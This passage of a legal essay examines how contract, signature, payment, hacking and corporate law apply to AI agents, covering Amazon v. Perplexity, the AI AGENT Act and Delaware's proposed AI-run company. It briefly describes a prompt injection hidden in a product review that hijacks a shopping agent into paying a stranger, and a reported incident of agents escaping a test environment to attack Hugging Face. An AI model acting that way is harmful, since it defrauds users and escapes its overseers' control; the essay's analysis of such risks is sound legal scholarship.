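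Combining firm attribution with relief for obvious errors is probably the best available rule. Firm attribution lets an honest seller trust an ordinary order without investigating who or what sent it. Relief for obvious errors gives sellers a reason to hold strange orders for an hour, which is almost no trouble for them. Users still have a reason to set spending caps, because an order for 20 chairs would look normal and the user would have to pay for it. Neither rule applies to the company that built the agent. The user might have a claim against it for supplying a defective service, but the company's terms are likely to limit what she can recover.

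Legislators have shown little urgency about writing such a rule. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven new committees, none of which concerns electronic agents. Their subjects include custody of pets after a divorce and subscription fees for car features.

Private bodies have moved faster. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for resolving disputes, argued in a 2026 paper that contract and agency law are ill-equipped for autonomous agents, according to Forkast (2026). In June it launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for consent and recourse in transactions between AI agents (Cejvan, 2026, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*). In Europe, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms that businesses could put in their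 contracts, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Such terms suit companies that trade regularly and can agree on limits beforehand, but they help much less when someone makes a one-off purchase from an unfamiliar shop.

### Signatures that bind and signatures that vouch

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A person can adopt a signature in advance by setting up an AI agent that will use it. If the agent then signs an order form, the signature is the person's, not the agent's, and the person must pay. Hollywood unions call a production company that has signed their agreement a "signatory". If the company's AI agent completed and signed the forms, the company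 would still be the signatory and would owe the union the notices and payments the agreement requires.

Other signatures vouch for a document's contents. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each document filed for a client. By presenting the document to the court, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its claims have support. An AI agent can write the brief and insert the lawyer's electronic signature, but it cannot make the certification true, because the certification is about what the lawyer did and believed.

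In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer signed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A colleague had done the research, and the signer had not read the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, treating the brief as the signer's own and the failure to check it as the offense.

Sworn statements are even less suitable for an agent. Federal law lets a person replace an oath with a signed declaration, made under penalty of perjury, that a statement is true. Perjury requires that the person did not believe the statement. If a landlord's AI agent signs 300 declarations stating that tenants owe rent, and the landlord reads none of them, no person has vouched for the claims. Attributing the declarations to the landlord would identify someone to punish, but the court would still have no witness who knew the facts. The inventor's statement that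 Stephen Thaler filed on behalf of his AI system had the same weakness.

During the American foreclosure crisis, bank employees mechanically signed thousands of sworn statements about loans they had never examined, a practice known as robo-signing. The signatures were meant to vouch for the facts in the statements, but the banks treated them as if they only had to be legally binding, like signatures on a contract. In 2012 five large banks agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

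The E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) let notaries, officials who confirm the identity of people signing important documents, use an electronic signature instead of a stamp. The signature must still come from "the person authorized to perform those acts". In an example from UETA's official comments, the notary is in the room with the buyer and checks the buyer's identity. Many states now allow the notary to appear by video, but the notary still does the check.

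Under the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification (eIDAS), a signatory is a natural person who creates an electronic signature. A company, as a legal person, creates an electronic seal instead. A qualified signature, which meets the regulation's highest standard, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and that nobody has altered it.

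For the more secure kinds of signature, the signatory must be able to keep the signing key under their "sole control", whereas for a seal the company only needs the key to be under its control. A company can therefore have an AI agent seal 5,000 invoices overnight and stay within the wording of this requirement. If a director hands a personal signing key to an AI agent, however, it is doubtful that the director still has sole control of it.

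National law decides whether a seal can also commit a company to a contract. Most sales in Europe need no signature, so the woman's agent could buy chairs there without signing anything. The regulation's stricter wording protects less than it seems to, because it covers who controls the key and not whether the signatory has read the document. A director who approves 100 contracts from an AI agent with 100 quick taps has validly signed all of them.

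## Users of accounts and websites

An AI agent can commit its user to a purchase without being a party to the contract, but at most large online shops it first has to log in to the user's account. The shops' terms are generally written as if whoever logs in is the account holder, and a human looking at a screen. Payment law similarly has rules for customers who pay and for other people who use a customer's card, but none for software.

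### What the terms prohibit

Amazon prohibits "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025). That wording fits a program that copies product listings in bulk better than one that buys a single item. Amazon's Conditions of Use also have provisions on agents, which apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. These provisions bind the customer, who accepted the terms, but it is less clear whether they bind the company that made the agent.

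Since February 20, 2026, eBay has banned "buy-for-me" agents and bots that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. Under the ban as described there, a customer who lets an agent search for a kettle and then reviews the order herself may be complying.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. If a customer asks for a kettle on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity maintains that login details stay on the customer's device, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

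Amazon and Perplexity had argued about agents before. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity had once shopped through Amazon accounts it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for customers. Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in the store unless the two companies reached terms. Amazon then found Comet logging in to customers' own accounts. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's legal complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Perplexity also declined to make Comet send a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

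Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. Amazon argued that access required its own authorization, which it had refused to give. Perplexity replied that only the users of its Comet browser had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

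In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. Amazon's position had support in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away a visitor carrying a shotgun even if a customer has lent the visitor the key to a safe deposit box.

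The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and set it aside on August 4. Judge Milan Smith reasoned for the court that "whoever" means a person, citing a statutory definition that lists individuals, companies and other organizations, much like the one in the Dictionary Act. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes him as writing that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

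That finding rules out the assistant as the user but leaves open whether the user was Perplexity or the customer. Smith decided that the customer had accessed the site, because the customer's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Smith also relied on the rule that judges read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, since Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of ordinary people who used an AI browser.

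The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, called this the right conclusion legally and technically. It fits the statute's wording, since "accesses" refers to contact with a computer. But the test has little to do with who makes the choices. Perplexity's servers work out the navigation whether the request to Amazon leaves from the customer's laptop or from a data center. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, the customer would type the same instruction and get the same product, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon.

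On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, so the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

### Breach of contract by the customer

Smith added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If the customer is the one who accessed the site, the customer is also the one who broke the terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's article where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close the account, which would harm the customer more than any damages a court would award.

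A website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, probably did not violate the anti-hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray note that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon would have a harder time with a contract claim against Perplexity if only Amazon's customers had accepted the terms. It might have to argue that Perplexity induced them to break their contracts. Goldman points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers apparently operated themselves.

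On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Smith's ruling depended on those servers having no direct contact with Amazon's, so evidence of such contact would seriously weaken the ruling.

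The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon can block an agent without a court ruling on who the user is, and an agent that evades the block may give Amazon better evidence for its next lawsuit.

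### Who pays when an agent overspends

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, limits a consumer's losses from "unauthorized" transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer" makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a thief takes a consumer's debit card and she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, she loses at most $50.

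The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or password, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has authority. The official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed, so the consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers.

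If the woman whose agent ordered 1,000 folding chairs instead of 10 had given it her debit card, her bank would owe her nothing. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the agent is not "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the company running the agent made the transfer, she had given that company her card details. She would have to recover her $48,000 from the seller or the agent's provider.

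She would be better off with a credit card, because the Truth in Lending Act lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods they did not accept and withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, which can take up to 90 days. If she refuses the chairs, she can probably keep her money during the dispute, although the seller can still sue her under the contract. The Act's $50 limit on unauthorized credit card use would not help her, because it too applies only when another person uses the card without authority.

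A payment made by a hijacked agent is harder to classify. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a product review, and a consumer's agent follows it and sends the stranger $2,000 from her bank account. The stranger is a person, had no authority, and never received her card details from her. She can argue that the stranger made the transfer through her agent, as a thief might through a stolen phone. The bank can answer that the payment came from software she had chosen and equipped. She has a reasonable chance of winning, because the Act makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

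| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card, and she reports it at once | She loses at most $50 | She loses at most $50 |
| Her agent orders too much | She bears the loss as against the bank | She can dispute the charge if she refuses the goods |
| A stranger hijacks her agent | Unsettled, with a good argument for the $50 limit | Unsettled, with a good argument for the $50 limit |

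The best protection is a spending limit that the bank enforces. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes new technical standards through which other companies can learn how much an agent may spend. If the bank knew the limit was $500, it could refuse a payment of $48,000. If it paid anyway, the Act would not clearly help the customer, because it provides for notice that someone has lost all authority but not for notice of a limit. Regulators could remove that doubt by treating a payment above a known limit as unauthorized.

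Agent providers can reduce mistakes with confirmation prompts and keep logs of what the agent did and why. Many disclaim responsibility for purchases, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts the whole risk on the user. Senator Mark Warner has asked the Treasury to develop rules for AI agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

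### A right to appoint an agent

Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, on July 21, 2026. It would give people a right of delegation, which would let them have AI agents use large platforms for them "on the same terms as a user". The June draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), grants this right to "each end user of a large online platform". Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that the draft covers platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers.

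The bill calls these programs "custodial user agents". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that users could appoint them to shop, post content and change account settings. Platforms would have to provide an interface for them on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms", with access equivalent to that of the platform's own agents. A platform could still revoke a malicious agent's access, but it would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission, which could review them.

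Providers would have to register with the FTC first and could lose their registration for breaking the rules. An agent would have to follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records. It could not use the data for advertising. In practice, these duties would fall on the provider.

The duties resemble those that agency law imposes on a human agent, but the bill omits agency law's rules on when an agent's acts bind the principal. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle whether the booking binds the user, or how the user, hotel, platform and provider should share the loss. It also would not change the outcome for the woman with the chairs, though the FTC might penalize her agent's provider for ignoring her instructions.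 She would not necessarily receive any of that money.

The bill also does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. It assumes that agents will use a separate interface where the platform can identify them. Perplexity could register and use that interface, but the bill would not settle its dispute with Amazon over how Comet works now. S. 5051 is before the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

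### Why platforms want a human at the screen

Security is the platforms' best reason for restricting agents. A shop that cannot distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's program will find it harder to spot hijacked accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The attack came after the hearing in Amazon's appeal, and the British law firm Bristows asks in *Agentic AI* whether it might have changed the result. The court had called Amazon's evidence of a security risk weak. Escaped experimental agents pose a different threat from a shopping assistant, but the incident supports letting platforms require identification and block agents that misbehave.

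The platforms' other reason is advertising. Practical Ecommerce (2026) reports that Amazon earned $47 billion from advertising services in the first nine months of 2025. An agent that goes straight to the best product skips the sponsored ones. Amazon instead objects that agents bypass its personalized recommendations and give customers a worse experience, but customers who choose an agent have presumably decided they don't need those recommendations.

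Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison partly fits Muse, which Meta offers to the public as a service. But a restaurant has no say when a customer sends a friend to collect dinner, and an agent that shops for one account holder is at least as similar to that friend as to a delivery app. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, Rufus and Buy For Me. A customer limited to these would be represented by agents whose maker earns money from sellers' advertisements.

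A platform can exclude an agent that identifies itself, which helps explain why Perplexity refused to label Comet. Requiring agents to identify themselves is therefore fair only if the law also limits the grounds for excluding them, as S. 5051 does. Shops would still lose advertising income, and they might recover it through higher prices or fees. "Fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" is a phrase from patent licensing, where it allows the owner to charge a reasonable royalty. The bill might similarly let Amazon charge Perplexity for access, and Perplexity's customers would then cover the lost advertising income.

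## Companies run by AI agents

Some AI agents now run whole businesses. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment in which an AI agent named Luna decides what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire.

Because a company is already a legal person, an AI agent running one could use the company's powers without being a person itself. The state laws that exclude AI from the definition of "person" would not obviously prevent this. The main obstacles are the rules on who may direct or own a company.

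### Directors and members

Delaware's rules matter most because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. The Delaware Code requires a corporation's board to have one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person". According to the blog post *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, California and Nevada also require directors to be natural persons, and Nevada requires them to be at least 18. An AI agent or another company therefore cannot be a director in any of these states.

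Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons, but the rule covers who the directors are and not how they decide, so a human director can approve whatever an AI agent recommends. The same section of the Delaware Code lets a corporation's founding certificate give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", without the word "natural". A founder could arguably name a second company and leave an agent to run it. A director who approves everything still owes duties to the corporation, and shareholders can sue over a breach. The rule therefore does more to ensure that someone is accountable than to ensure that a human makes the decisions.

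A limited liability company (LLC) does not need a board. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that sets out who runs the company and how. LLC statutes generally do not require members or managers to be natural persons, so companies can fill either role.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argues that this flexibility already lets software control a company. He describes the method in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016):

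1. A woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program determines.
3. She transfers the program to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The second step works because a contract can refer to almost anything, including an algorithm's output. If the agreement says that the company will buy whatever the program selects, the program's selection has legal effect even though the program is not a person. After the fourth step, the company owns the program that controls it, and nobody has the power to overrule that program. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's response from the standpoint of Swiss law, describes the result as de facto legal personhood.

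The fourth step is the doubtful one. In states that follow a widely used uniform statute, an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Critics can answer that the 90 days are meant to give heirs or creditors time to find a new member. They can add that the statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a company with no members would have no agreement for the program to act under. It would also be surprising if legislators had authorized ownerless companies by saying nothing about them. Another reaction, which Bayern calls "honest horror", is that the survival of humanity may depend on rejecting his premises.

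Bayern (2019) replies that the missing member hardly matters. The woman could stay on as a member and promise by contract never to change the agreement. Or the company could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously, so that in practice they would never act. Either company has members, so the 90-day rule would not dissolve it, yet the program would still be in control.

Keeping a passive member is a good answer to the argument about the statute's wording, but it gives up part of the original claim. Unlike a company with no members, this company still has a person whom a judge can summon, question and perhaps hold liable. She might also break her promise not to interfere if the program started ordering illegal goods. Bayern's method appears to be untested in court, and the version with a passive member is much more likely to survive than the one without.

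If one state allowed AI agents to run companies, a company formed there could operate in the other states. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubted in 2025 that an AI agent could start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's procedures. Legislators passed a joint resolution that year calling for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design it. In July 2026 Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, presented the result in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). "AIC"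 stands for artificial intelligence company.

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Each AIC has one manager, which must be an AI agent, and one member, which owns the company. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

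The draft uses Delaware's ordinary definition of "person" and adds only that the word also means an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". The agent therefore counts as a person only in rules about the manager's job, which is much narrower than general personhood. The draft also makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", contrary to the Restatement's position that a program cannot be an agent in law.

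The draft also uses presumptions to establish what an AIC knew and intended. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. For an agent built on a large language model, the presumed knowledge could include much of what has ever been published. For example, a chair shop run as an AIC would have difficulty denying that it knew households seldom order 1,000 folding chairs.

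The member holds the powers that remain with humans. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. The member must also sign the company's official filings under penalty of perjury. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, which rules out the last step of Bayern's method.

**Supervision.** A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide which companies may take part. The committee could exempt those companies from regulations and licensing requirements if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. In principle, an applicant could therefore ask to be exempted from a rule requiring a licensed human to do certain work. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply, and banking would be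 excluded. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut their agent down. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately on reasonable suspicion of a violation. The participant could appeal to the committee, but could not appeal the committee's decision to a court under the state's administrative law. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the Act would expire after 36.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose that it is a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it, and that its owner has a liability shield. The other side also accepts that any dispute will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

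Under the draft, an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which is defined as an "entity", and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, an AIC could sell to a restaurant chain but not to a human being, and Andon Market could not become an AIC. That may not be what the drafters meant, because the required disclosures include where counterparties can send complaints about consumer protection. The same definition means that only a company or similar organization can apply to own an AIC during the trial, although another part of the draft allows a human owner.

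According to Quinn, the draft had not reached the General Assembly by November 19, 2026. A legislator on the subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware that the Assembly would not consider it before 2027. The draft needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 asking for documents about the plan. Reports of a similar proposal in Argentina remain unconfirmed.

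### Who pays when an AIC causes harm

The draft protects an AIC's owner only if the company is "adequately capitalized". It must have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum. The owner loses the protection by using the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, or by letting it operate outside its stated purpose. "Willful" is broader here than usual, because it includes violations the owner should have known about.

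Suppose a logistics company owns an AIC whose agent runs a refrigerated warehouse for food businesses. The AIC must hold at least $10,000 and holds slightly more. One night the agent sets the temperature wrong and spoils goods worth $1 million.

Without the AIC, the food businesses could argue that the agent was the logistics company's tool and that its mistake was therefore the company's own. The draft blocks this argument for a properly funded AIC by providing that the owner is not liable under agency law, or merely because the AIC was its "instrumentality". The AIC owes $1 million but can pay about $10,000.

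But the draft also requires the owner to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. A $1 million debt leaves the AIC far short. Under a literal reading, the food businesses could make the logistics company pay the whole sum, and the shield would protect almost nothing. A judge might reject that reading, because the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for companies to take part. The drafters need to settle which reading they intend. Jenkins (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, writing on a business law blog, questioned whether the new entity would provide the intended protection. Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator*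 films.

### Ohio's opposite rule

Ohio's pending H.B. 469 would bar an AI system from serving as "an officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and Strohacker explains that any such appointment would be void. The bill goes further than Delaware's current rule on directors because it would also cover LLC managers. But like Delaware's rule, it would not stop a human from approving whatever an agent recommends.

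The two states' rules would conflict if the warehouse were in Ohio. An Ohio judge would normally apply Delaware law to decide who may manage a Delaware company, so the agent might keep its position. Liability is a harder question. Ohio's bill makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, and it also prevents corporations from using liability exemptions granted "under Ohio law" to avoid that responsibility. The AIC's liability protection comes from Delaware law, so the second provision may not apply to it. The food businesses would do better to argue that the logistics company is itself an owner or user of the agent, and that Ohio law governs an injury in Ohio.

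### Many small companies, one model

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, argues that legal persons run by AI agents defeat liability rules even when each one meets its capital requirement (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). He reasons that liability makes people careful only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, and that an owner can avoid paying by splitting a business into many small companies, which costs almost nothing when software runs them all.

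Suppose the logistics company has 100 such warehouses and $1 million of capital in total. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that an agent at one of them will spoil $1 million of goods. A monitoring system that costs $20,000 a year would prevent this.

| | One company with $1 million | 100 companies with $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| What the victims of one accident can collect | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
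| Owner's expected loss per year | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Is the $20,000 monitoring system worth buying? | Yes | No |

The capital and the harm are the same in both columns. Splitting the business only moves the loss to the owners of the food. Raising the minimum capital to $15,000 would make little difference, which is why Zucca says that capital requirements for each entity lose their effect.

He also points out that if all 100 agents run on the same model, a single defect could spoil the goods in every warehouse on the same night, causing $100 million of harm. The companies could pay only $1 million between them, whether or not the owner had split the business. Insurance works badly here because it relies on accidents happening to different customers at different times.

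The developer of the model is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca writes that developers bear only a small fraction of the harm under present rules. If the defect would cause harm once in 250 years on average, the unpaid loss of $99 million comes to $396,000 a year. A developer that bore all of it would have reason to spend up to that amount on prevention each year, but one that bore 5 percent would have reason to spend only up to $19,800. Zucca takes the 5 percent figure from the rules for securitization, which require banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors to keep at least that share of the risk. He concludes that developers should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using their models cannot pay, or the full harm from defects if nobody can observe their safety work.

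Ordinary capital rules would not solve this problem either. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A defect that causes losses once in 250 years falls outside that standard, so making it four times rarer would not reduce the capital the developer must hold. Zucca instead proposes to combine the liability of companies under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital for that liability.

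The Delaware draft does none of these three things. Its trial would still limit the splitting, because a company must apply separately for each business it wants to test, and the committee would notice 100 applications from one warehouse operator. The committee could also ask which model each agent uses. These protections would disappear if AICs became an ordinary form of company, because they depend on the committee.

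### Control by natural persons

In *The Rights Monster*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI, including those of companies run entirely by machines, would start a slide toward the disempowerment of humans. In their view, the Delaware plan gives an agent the rights of a corporation in practice, because the agent exercises them even though the company holds them. They want the law to require natural persons to control AI systems. They would also require registration, and decisions that humans can read in court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability.

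The slippery-slope argument is stronger here than in many cases because Delaware has a financial reason to move from a trial to permanent law. Taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue and that she hopes to make AICs permanent if the tests go well. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the plan's public advocates are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. They are the people best placed to judge the trial, and they would have reasons to call it a success.

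The draft allows for some human control. An owner can retrain the agent or dissolve the company, and the agent must record every action it takes. But a judge may not be able to tell from a record of 40,000 temperature settings why the agent chose any of them. The owner also need not be human. The draft forbids an AIC to own another AIC, but doesn't expressly forbid it to own an ordinary LLC that owns one. Each AIC must have a human "member representative" who acts for the owner, but the draft doesn't require this person to supervise the agent.

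Supporters' best answer comes from Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who argue that a ban on AICs would drive the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court, rather than into companies with careful human managers. An AIC gives an injured party a log of what happened and a named defendant with some money. Against Zucca, supporters can add that an owner can already form 100 ordinary LLCs with no minimum capital or committee oversight. Against Hoel and Aguirre, they can say that an AIC always has an owner and an off switch, which a company built by Bayern's method might not have.

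I find this convincing as a case for a small trial, but much less so as a case for the liability shield. Delaware could make agents visible to the courts through a company's name, registration number and log, and still leave owners liable. Supporters would answer that nobody would volunteer without the shield. That may be true while ordinary LLCs offer one with fewer conditions, but then the trial attracts companies partly by letting them avoid paying for the harm it studies.

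The legislature could answer much of the criticism with modest changes. It could pool the liability of AICs under common control, which would restore the result in the first column of the warehouse table. It could also require each applicant to name the developer of its model, and give the member representative a duty to supervise the agent and the power to stop it. Making developers liable would be harder, because most are outside Delaware and would not be parties to the trial.
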